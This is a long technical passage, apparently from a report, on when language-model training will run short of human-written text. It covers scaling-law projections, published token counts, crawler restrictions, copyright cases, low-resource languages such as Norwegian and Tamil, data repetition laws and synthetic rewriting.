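The other projection starts from compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model gets the lowest loss for its compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute, then N = D/20, and the usual rule C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20. Solving for D gives:

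D = √(20C/6)

The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a developer with 100 times more compute needs only ten times more text. A training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP needs about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest runs to reach that size around 2028, and the stock of human text to have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by then.

Most developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. They often train a smaller model on more text because a smaller model costs less to run for each user. This is called overtraining, and Villalobos and colleagues measure it in tokens per parameter. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter, so it was overtrained by a factor of about ten.

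For a fixed amount of compute, overtraining by a factor of five means using √5, or 2.2, times as much text. Epoch AI calculates that this would bring forward the date when models will have used all the available text from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 would take ten times as much text and bring the date forward to 2025. Developers were never likely to overtrain the biggest models that much, since it would have made them much less capable than their compute allowed. They can overtrain small models even more without extra text. Alibaba trained every size of its Qwen3 family on the same 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest one.

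A developer that runs out of new text can still improve its models by making them larger. Epoch AI calculates that, for a developer limited to 300 trillion tokens, this could bring as much improvement as about 100 times more compute would with unlimited text. Progress would then level off.

### Why a tenfold uncertainty moves the date so little

The stock could be 100 trillion tokens or 1,000 trillion, which sounds too vague to support any date. But the date depends on the logarithm of the stock. If developers now use D tokens and multiply this by g every year, the number of years until they need the whole stock S is:

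t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

Suppose the largest training sets contain 30 trillion tokens. The table gives the number of years left at two rates of growth.

| Stock | Training sets grow 2.5× a year | Training sets grow 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 1.3 years | 3.0 years |
| 300 trillion | 2.5 years | 5.7 years |
| 1,000 trillion | 3.8 years | 8.6 years |

At the faster rate, developers double their use of text every nine months, so doubling the stock would make it last only nine months longer. A stock at the top of the tenfold range would last two and a half years longer than one at the bottom. The formula ignores new writing, but if the stock grew by 5% a year, 300 trillion tokens would last less than two months longer.

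The failed 2022 forecast is a test of the formula. Between the two versions, the estimated stock of text rose from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. At growth of 2.4 times a year, a 30-fold increase should delay the forecast date by 3.9 years, and the date moved from 2024 to 2028.

The growth rate matters much more. If growth falls from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year, every date in the table is more than twice as far away, and if training sets stop growing, developers never reach the limit. At 2.4 times a year, the tenfold uncertainty about the stock accounts for only 2.6 of the six years in the official range, 2026 to 2032. Much of the rest must come from uncertainty about how fast demand will grow.

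### What current models train on

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish the number of training tokens. Tramel (2026) tabulates these counts through February 2026. Later counts are in technical reports, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026). The count for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling model is from Willison's *Inkling* (2026).

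| Model | Year | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 2026 | 28.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 2026 | 20 trillion |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 2026 | 45 trillion, including images, audio and video |
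| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, 32B (MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi) | 2026 | 22 trillion |

The forecast of demand was about right for a year. The largest token counts rose 2.3-fold from Llama 3.1 in July 2024 to Qwen3 in May 2025. Another year at that pace would have taken them above 80 trillion, but the table's highest text-only count for 2026 is DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion, slightly less than Alibaba used for Qwen3. From Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-V4, growth was only about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the right-hand column of the earlier table would be the better guide, at least for open models, and training sets would reach the size of a 300-trillion-token stock in about 2032.

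The pause doesn't prove that these developers ran out of text. Their counts are still well below the roughly 100 trillion different tokens the estimate implies, and a developer may prefer to use compute for better text or later stages of training.

The counts also overstate how much human writing the models were trained on. K2-Horizon's developers generated about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text with other models, so nearly half of its 22 trillion training tokens may be synthetic. Arcee, an American company, generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion. Some counts also include repeated text. OLMo 2's 6 trillion tokens are one and a half passes over a smaller collection.

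The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. Motif's tokenizer can merge several common words into one token, so the model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared. A difference of about 20% hardly affects the exhaustion date, but it's enough to reverse the order of two models in a table like this one.

The supply of new human text is small by comparison. Nvidia added 173 billion tokens when it refreshed its collection of public GitHub code for Nemotron 3 Ultra with material up to September 2025. That is less than 1% of the 20 trillion tokens the model trained on.

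Villalobos and colleagues published the revised version of their forecast in June 2024, before any model in the table was released. They therefore based their projection of demand on earlier models, most of which had smaller training sets.

### What closed developers don't disclose

The most capable models are missing from the table. OpenAI and Google didn't publish the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated it from compute. They took an outside estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for each model, assumed 20 tokens per parameter, and got about 13 trillion tokens.

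The same method gives a rough estimate of the data a frontier model might need now. If the outside guess of 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos Preview is right, a training run of that size would take 58 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or 129 trillion if the model were overtrained by a factor of five. If token use then grew from 129 trillion by 2.5 times a year, a developer would need the whole stock of 300 trillion within 11 months.

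These numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. The ratio of 20 comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, which the largest models often don't, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the compute went into pretraining. A closed developer may also have repeated its text several times or generated much of it. To tell how close frontier models are to the limit, outsiders would need to know how many different human-written tokens went into training, and even most open developers don't report that.

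Open weights don't guarantee open data either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists public sources, material acquired from third parties and synthetic data, but doesn't give the amount of each. Willison found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document on training data. By contrast, the K2-Horizon team released 21.6 terabytes of its training data along with the programs that produced it, so anyone can check what the model was trained on.

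### Websites that turn crawlers away

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens covers public text, whether or not developers are allowed to take it. Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save what they find. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but they can ignore it. The website can also forbid AI training in its terms of use or block known crawlers.

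Shayne Longpre of MIT leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI training sets. He and his colleagues checked which of the websites behind three widely used collections of web text now restricted crawlers. Among the best and most heavily used sources, the restricted share of tokens rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024, according to a December 2024 Nature feature by Nicola Jones.

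If the same thing happened to a third of the whole stock, the exhaustion date given by the formula would be only about five months earlier. That understates the loss, because the sites that restrict crawlers include newspapers and other publishers whose text is unusually good. Replacing a third of the best text with average web pages would probably make a model worse, even with the same number of tokens.

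Blocking also affects new developers more than established ones. A company that saved a newspaper's archive in 2022 still has its copy, and mainly loses what the newspaper has published since. A new competitor has to ask permission to use any of the archive or do without it.

### What courts and licences allow

Copyright could shrink the supply further, since most text on the web is copyrighted. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. AI companies argue that training a model on a text is like a person reading and learning from it, and that American law allows this as fair use.

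Several American judges ruled on that argument in 2025. In February, the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* rejected it for a company that had copied a publisher's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The two best-known rulings on language models followed in June, and the developers mostly won. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. He added that training without permission would often be illegal.

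Anthropic settled its case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. If an average book has 100,000 words, those books contain about 60 billion tokens, or 0.2% of a 30-trillion-token training set. At the same price per token, the full set would cost over $700 billion. The payment was compensation for piracy, not a licence fee, so it's a poor guide to what publishers would accept for a licence. But even at a hundredth of that price, the text would cost over $7 billion, far more than a university or a small company could pay.

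Licences therefore make most sense for limited amounts of text that a developer especially wants. OpenAI told Nature that its sources include partnerships for non-public data. Longpre expects academics to suffer most if paying for data becomes normal, because they can't afford the deals.

Paying people to write new text would be too expensive to solve the problem. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people, typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, or about 88 trillion tokens. This assumes that they take no days off and never pause to think. The new text would be a useful addition to the stock, but the wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

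### Private messages and posts

Far more text is inaccessible to crawlers. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about as many. Adding both to the public web would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. Villalobos told Nature that even a stock ten times larger would delay it by only around three years, as the formula implies.

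A developer is unlikely to get anything close to that. People wrote the messages without expecting anyone to train a model on them, and using them on a large scale would seriously violate their privacy and probably bring lawsuits. Much of the text is also short, repetitive or badly written. It belongs to several competing companies, so no single training run could use it all.

Some owners of private data already train models on it, within limits they set themselves. Nature reports that Meta has used images and audio from its virtual-reality headsets. Otter, a transcription service, trains on customers' recordings after removing identifying details, while Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content. Most private text is effectively unavailable to a company without a large platform of its own.

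### Languages with little text

A worldwide total also hides large differences between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, August 2026) reports that Chinese experts have warned that a shortage of good Chinese text could hold back the country's AI as much as American restrictions on chip exports. By one count, Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English, 6% for Spanish and 5% for Japanese.

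If usable text were divided the same way, the 300 trillion tokens would include about 147 trillion in English and only 4 trillion in Chinese. The true figure for Chinese could be quite different, because a site with a million pages may count the same as a site with ten. But a low share is plausible, since much Chinese writing appears inside apps. Stan notes that WeChat, the country's main messaging service, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outside developers. Chinese publishers have also started to forbid AI training on their work.

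Chinese developers have built large training sets despite the shortage of Chinese text. DeepSeek and Alibaba used 33 and 36 trillion tokens, among the highest counts any developer has published. If only about 4 trillion are available in Chinese, most of the rest must be in other languages, in computer code or written by models. Alibaba's set covers 119 languages and dialects. These companies lack text about subjects that people mostly discuss in Chinese, such as local law, medicine and history, and a model that learns reasoning from English pages won't necessarily learn about these subjects.

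China's government has responded with a plan, announced in June 2026, to build national training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, farming, self-driving cars and robots. These could help with industrial uses of AI, but they wouldn't replace the everyday writing locked inside WeChat.

Text runs out much sooner in smaller languages. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Norwegian collection that grew from 25 billion tokens to 88 billion by early 2025, after the team added newspaper articles, broadcast transcripts and an updated collection from the national library. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on over 370 times as much text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 88 billion tokens are enough for a model with 4.4 billion parameters, so training a larger Norwegian model requires repeating text or relying mostly on text in other languages.

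Even less text is ready to use in Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model whose developers gathered 39 billion different tokens and repeated some of them to reach 50 billion, or 20 for each of the model's 2.5 billion parameters. Preparing the text took more time than training the model, partly because the developers had to convert scanned and badly encoded books.

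About 8.8 billion tokens of machine-translated Tamil were available, but they used only 1.5 billion because translated text had made their previous model worse. For Tamil typed in Latin letters, they had little choice but to rely on machine-generated text. People had written only about 20 million of the 1.35 billion such tokens in the training set, and the rest came from machine translation and from conversations generated by another model.

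## How much does repeating the same data help?

A developer who can't find more Tamil or Norwegian text can train on the same text again. One full pass over the training data is called an epoch. Before 2023, developers trained most large language models for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing text at all.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice by training more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens each. One was trained only on fresh text. The other was trained on the same 44 billion tokens about four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher. By the earlier conversion between loss and compute, closing that gap would take about 1.2 to 1.4 times as much compute. In a separate test on 19 language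 tasks, models with 4.2 billion parameters did about equally well with up to four epochs, but their scores began to fall with more.

### Effective data

Muennighoff and colleagues calculate effective data, the fresh-text equivalent of repeated text, as follows:

effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant fitted to experiments. The formula assumes that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the pass before it. If that fraction is δ, the passes are together worth U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U and so on, and the total stays below U/δ. The exponential is a smooth approximation to this sum, with R* = (1 − δ)/δ. A fit to 182 of the training runs gave an R* of 15.4, so each repetition was worth about 6% less than the last.

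For 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| No limit | No limit | 1.64 trillion |

The first few repetitions help nearly as much as new text. After 16 passes, another pass helps less than 40% as much as the same amount of new text, and after 40 passes, about 8% as much.

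Four passes over the 88 billion tokens of Norwegian text would give 328 billion effective tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 16 billion parameters instead of 4.4 billion.

Developers can also fill the gap with code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of a model's English training text with Python code, and its average score on the language tasks didn't fall. They suggest doubling a small collection by adding code and then training on everything four times, which gives eight times as many training tokens.

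### When more passes make a model worse

In the formula, another pass always helps at least a little, but in real training too many passes cause overfitting, in which the model memorises details of its training text that don't recur elsewhere and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this, for instance, in models trained for 44 passes, but left most such runs out of the fit because the formula couldn't represent them. They argued that a developer can stop training before the loss rises. That works during a run, but someone planning the run needs to know in advance when the loss will start to rise.

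Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. They therefore looked for the lowest loss they could reach with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

With ordinary training settings, extra passes eventually raised the loss of a 300-million-parameter model. Making the model bigger didn't solve this. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the researchers had tuned the number of passes for each. The best loss they could get was 3.75. They then tried four remedies:

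- **Stronger regularisation**, meaning settings that discourage memorising. The most important was weight decay, and for the largest models the best value was about 30 times the usual one.
- **Larger models.** With weight decay tuned, the loss fell steadily as models grew, along a curve that levels off at 3.43.
- **Ensembles.** The researchers trained several models on the same text with different random seeds and averaged their logits. Three models with 300 million parameters each, used together, did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. When both the size and the number of models grow without limit, the fitted curve levels off at 3.17.
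- **Distillation.** Running an ensemble is expensive, so the researchers had eight models jointly generate text and trained one small model on a mixture of this and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best ordinary model of its size.

They measured the benefit by how much more text the ordinary recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe | Saving with models they trained | Saving at the estimated limit |
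|---|---|---|
| One large, strongly regularised model | 2.09× | 2.29× |
| An ensemble of such models | 3.75× | 5.17× |

The 5.17× figure is less certain than the 3.75× figure because it comes from fitting a curve to the estimated limits of other curves. The five-model ensemble behind the 3.75× figure probably took about 10,000 times as much compute as a single model of the size that the Chinchilla ratio gives for 200 million tokens.

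Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the saving would stay about the same with more text. But the largest published training sets are about 20,000 times bigger. If a fivefold saving held at that scale, and training sets grew 2.5 times a year, public text would run out less than two years later than it would without the saving.

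Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. The researchers describe this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. However, repetition and ensembling account for only part of that saving, because the researchers also tuned the batch size for the smaller dataset, which alone added about 4 points, while the 73-billion-token run used the original settings.

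In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found another remedy that adds to the benefit of strong weight decay. They also train the model to predict the next token from copies of the text with random tokens blanked out, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised passages. They estimate that this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

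### Why forecasts from fresh text go wrong

Scarce data also makes a developer's forecasts less reliable. A scaling law fitted to runs on fresh text gives the same prediction for 3.2 billion new tokens as for 200 million tokens used 16 times.

In May 2026, Lovelace and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

Here the third term counts every repeated token as a fresh one, and the last term adds a penalty for repetition. The penalty rises with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. P is a constant to fit. A more detailed version has four constants, and its penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions.

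The next table applies three laws to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, using constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their own runs. The last column uses the detailed version of the penalty.

| Passes | Loss if repeats count as fresh | Loss with effective data | Loss with overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.30 |
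| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.41 |

The three laws make nearly the same prediction at four passes. Between eight and 16 passes, the first two predict further improvement, while the third predicts that the model will get worse. If the third is right, a forecast based on fresh text would be 1% too low at four passes, 4% at eight and 14% at 16.

The runs support the third law. In the runs with repeated text, effective data explained 58% of the variation in loss, while the versions with a penalty explained 95% to 99%. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on up to 6 billion unique tokens, but the runs with repeated text used at most 800 million.

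They also tested the laws by using each one to plan a training run with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula gave a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten passes over the data. The effective-data law gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When the researchers trained all three models, the new law's model had the lowest loss, about 5% below that of the Chinchilla model.

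Muennighoff and colleagues had instead recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the basic Chinchilla constants, which the older analysis had taken from another team's runs. When they fitted those constants to Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-pass runs, the older law also implied that larger models were better. The correction also improved the fit of the fresh-data formula, which then explained 86% of the variation in loss across the 182 runs. Allowing for repetition raised this to 93%.

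The question isn't fully settled, though. Muennighoff and colleagues had tested their advice with over 400 times more compute than the run above. With 25 billion unique tokens, their smaller model beat the larger one chosen using the Chinchilla formula.

R* depends on the training settings. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.8 with ordinary weight decay and 14.0 with weight decay ten times stronger. When they fitted the same formula to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, they got 23.8. With R* anywhere from 7.8 to 23.8, 100 billion tokens seen four times are worth between 349 and 382 billion tokens seen once, so the choice of R* hardly matters. It matters much more if the tokens are seen 40 times, when they could be worth from 870 billion to 2 trillion.

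### Bound by compute, data or model size

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the idea of effective data but let R* depend on the size of the model and its supply of text. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, and found:

R* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

K is another fitted constant. Repetition helps less when a model is larger or already has a lot of text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives an R* of about 19 for the smallest model and 4 for the largest.

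Qin and colleagues use this law to divide training into three situations. A compute-bound model would still improve with more passes over the same text. A data-bound model has gained almost all it can from repetition and needs new text. A model-bound one has enough text and compute but too few parameters to use them. As models grow, R* falls, so a model trained on a fixed collection of text becomes data-bound after fewer passes. Extrapolating from their small models, Qin and colleagues conclude that the popular rule of four passes suits only models with about 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models would need fewer passes.

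That extrapolation may be too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that saw its text four times, their law implies a loss about 2% higher than with fresh text, but Muennighoff and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.5%. The two teams used different text, so the comparison is only a rough check.

Xu and colleagues also found that the value of new text depends on the size of the model. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and data, which implies that going from 100 to 400 million unique tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in every model. In their experiments, with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it helped the larger models more. They therefore put both quantities inside one term:

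L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Extra text hardly matters when the model is very small, because the first part of the sum dominates, and extra parameters hardly matter when text is very limited, because the second part dominates. The constant ρ sets how sharp the transition is between these two cases.

### When only one ingredient is scarce

A developer rarely has to repeat everything. To train a Norwegian model, for example, a developer can repeat the Norwegian text many times and use each English page only once. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple, 2026) covers more than 2,000 training runs on such mixtures, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics or other specialised material, and the plentiful text was mostly general English.

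The number of passes over the scarce text is:

passes = scarce text's share of training × total training tokens / unique scarce tokens

For example, if a model trains on 54 billion tokens, 1.9% of them German, and only 50 million unique German tokens are available, it sees each one about 20 times. This mixture was close to the best for a model with 539 million parameters. Across the experiments, the best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, well above the usual four. The plentiful text keeps supplying new material, which acts as a form of regularisation.

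Repeating data still helps only up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfit the scarce text sooner, but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

Their scaling law adds the two kinds of text together:

effective data = plentiful tokens + τ × effective scarce tokens

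A formula like Muennighoff and colleagues' gives the effective number of scarce tokens, while plentiful tokens count in full. The effective number levels off as the scarce data is repeated. The constant τ is the value of a scarce token relative to a plentiful one.

Developers sometimes create the scarcity themselves by using a strict quality filter, which leaves less text, so the model has to repeat it more. Sedova and colleagues compared the top 1% of a web collection, about 26 million tokens, with a much larger set from the rest of the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the stricter filter and 2.33 with the looser one, because the stricter filter kept too few pages for a run that long.

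### How well the new laws extrapolate

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compared several laws on runs that they had left out of the fit. Their own law separates three reasons for a high loss:

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The terms stand for too few parameters, too little training and overfitting. T is the total number of tokens processed, including repeats. The loss is then:

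L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h)

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the formula can't predict a higher loss, however little text there is. The law applies to the lowest loss reached during training, so it assumes the developer stops before overfitting sets in.

Bryant and Liu tried it on five published sets of language-model runs and on four small experiments of their own, including one with handwritten digits and one with children's stories. It extrapolated best in 16 of 18 tests. But on the children's stories, its error for the runs with the most compute was more than twice that of Muennighoff and colleagues' law.

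The next table compares three of the new laws on runs outside their fits:

| Law | Runs in the fit | Runs to predict | Typical error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100 to 300 million unique tokens | 400 million unique tokens | 0.2% |
| Bryant and Liu | About 90% of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs | The 10% with the most compute | 6% |
| Qin and colleagues | Models of 14 and 30 million parameters | Models of 60 to 600 million parameters | 8% |

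The new laws were more accurate than the old ones on the same runs. In Xu and colleagues' test, the Chinchilla formula had an error of about 1%, five times the new law's error. In Bryant and Liu's test, the Chinchilla formula was off by 9% and the effective-data law by 8%. But Xu and colleagues only predicted results for datasets with a third more unique text than the largest one they fitted. The two harder tests had errors of 6% and 8%, while the best public forecasts for models trained on fresh text were within 1%. With an error of 6%, a developer can't tell whether one more pass would help.

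The new laws also make very different predictions far outside the data they were fitted to. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both trained small models on text from the DCLM web collection. Kim and colleagues' curves imply a loss of about 1.9 with unlimited text and compute, while Xu and colleagues' curve levels off at 0.3, far below other estimates of the irreducible loss.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion unique tokens and wants to train a 32-billion-parameter model on them twice. The second pass is worth about a quarter as much as 10 trillion new tokens under Qin and colleagues' law, but about 85% as much under Lovelace and colleagues' law, in which the penalty for repetition is tiny when a model has so much text per parameter. Neither team trained models anywhere near that size.

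The developer could settle the question with a new ladder of small runs, but a shortage of training data means the ladder needs more of them. When data is repeated, the runs have to cover different numbers of passes as well as different model sizes and amounts of text. The results also change with weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues used 153 runs to fit their law at one setting of weight decay and another 138 at a second. Qin and colleagues used more than 250,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, although their largest model had only 600 million parameters.

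## Can models write their own training data?

Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. For example, a developer can have one model rewrite a page and then train another model on both versions, instead of training it on the same page twice. Developers produce synthetic data in four main ways, which differ in where any new information comes from.

| Practice | Example | Source of new information |
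|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | A model turns a web page into an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers | The page, plus anything the rewriter adds from memory |
| Generating from a prompt | A model writes a textbook chapter about a keyword | The generator's own training |
| Distillation | A small model trains on a larger model's answers | The larger model, so the information is new only to the small one |
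| Verified generation | A model writes many solutions to a programming problem, and the developer keeps those that pass a test | The test results |

These practices overlap. A model rewriting a page may explain a term that the page left unexplained, which is a form of distillation. But rewriting can help even when it adds no facts, because it presents the same facts in several forms.

### How much rewritten text to mix in

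In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues at Meta trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rephrase web pages and write textbook chapters from keywords. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training only on web text.

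Training only on textbook chapters was clearly worse, and making them a third of the data began to help only after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30%. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may have come from the rewriter cleaning up bad pages.

A larger model doesn't necessarily write better training text. Kang and colleagues got better results from an 8-billion-parameter rewriter than from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter rewriter was no better and sometimes worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) puts the useful limit lower, at about a billion parameters for most prompts. In its main experiments, with 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on 21 billion tokens, the choice of prompt mattered most, and formats suited to teaching worked better than plain paraphrase. Adding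 synthetic text raised scores by about 5 points, but the models still needed original web text for common sense and variety of language.

Rewriting also takes compute. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include it in the budget:

total compute = 6ND + 4MsD

6ND is the usual estimate of the compute needed to train the new model, M is the size of the rewriter, and s is the share of the training text that is rewritten. The factor of 4 covers reading the original and writing the new version. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and a 32% share, rewriting adds 36% to the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model, but less than 2% for a 22-billion-parameter model.

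This helps explain why the best share of model-written text rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. Roberts and colleagues forecast the 32% from runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, then trained four 22-billion-parameter models with different shares. The model with 32% had the lowest loss, within 1.1% of the forecast. Its loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte across 16 kinds of text, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on human text.

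A third of that improvement came from computer code. The human text contained little code, while the rewriter had trained on a lot of it. On two collections of ordinary web pages, the rewritten text didn't help at all. Much of the gain therefore looks like distillation from the rewriter. But the rewriter's ability didn't limit the new model's, which had a lower loss on 10 of the 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute.

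### When human text is scarce

In those experiments, developers could have used more human text instead. Three other experiments gave models a small, fixed stock of human text and compared rewriting with repetition:

- Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, continued their earlier work on training with unlimited compute.
- Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, trained a rewriter to stay faithful to its sources.
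- Roberts and colleagues used a rewriter that had trained on the same small stock of text as the new model.

| Experiment | New models | Human text | Rewriter | Gain over repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million parameters | 200 million tokens | 8 billion parameters | Like having 1.48 to 1.8 times as much human text |
| Yu and Xiong | 400 million to 2 billion | 0.4 to 4 billion tokens | 1 billion parameters | 3.4 to 8.6 times the effective tokens |
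| Roberts and colleagues | 550 million to 3 billion | 5 billion tokens | Same size as the new model | Lower loss at every size |

Kim and colleagues had already tuned the number of passes and the weight decay, so their gain is beyond what well-tuned repetition achieves. The gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document. Joining all the rewrites of a page into one long document raised it from 1.48 to 1.64 times, and inserting written reasoning between the parts of the original page raised it to 1.8 times. But the model that wrote the rewrites had trained on tens of thousands of times more text than the new model, so it could have supplied outside knowledge.

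Yu and Xiong's figure is larger partly because they measured accuracy on nine question-answering tests instead of loss on web text. Some of their synthetic text was questions and answers, and they rewarded the rewriter for text related to a collection of written tasks. Their 2-billion-parameter model scored 58.6%, compared with 54.5% for one trained on repeated text and 57.8% for one trained on 70 billion fresh tokens. Training on questions and answers probably explains part of the lead over fresh text.

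The rewriter in Yu and Xiong's experiment often invented things at first. Only 35% of the questions and answers it wrote were faithful to the source before its extra training, compared with 96% afterwards. When Yu and Xiong left out the reward for faithfulness, the synthetic text was worth less than half as much.

The experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closest to having a model write its own training data. The model that did the rewriting was trained only on the 5 billion tokens that the new model would train on, plus 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model. Mixing in its rewrites still gave a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes over the human text to 71% with enough for 24. The rewrites contained almost no new information, so the model must have learned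 more from the same text. The gain was smaller when the human text came from a better web collection.

It isn't clear whether paraphrasing keeps helping as models grow. Qin and colleagues compared it with repetition in models of up to 600 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition was better for those above about 190 million. They projected that paraphrasing would stop helping at 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their own 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against this, but that run had plenty of human text and a rewriter with outside knowledge of code. Their test with scarce text stopped at 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle the question either.

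### What Nvidia did and measured

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's researchers used five prompts to rewrite web pages of medium-high quality, which gave them 2.1 trillion new tokens. They had previously rewritten only the highest-quality pages.

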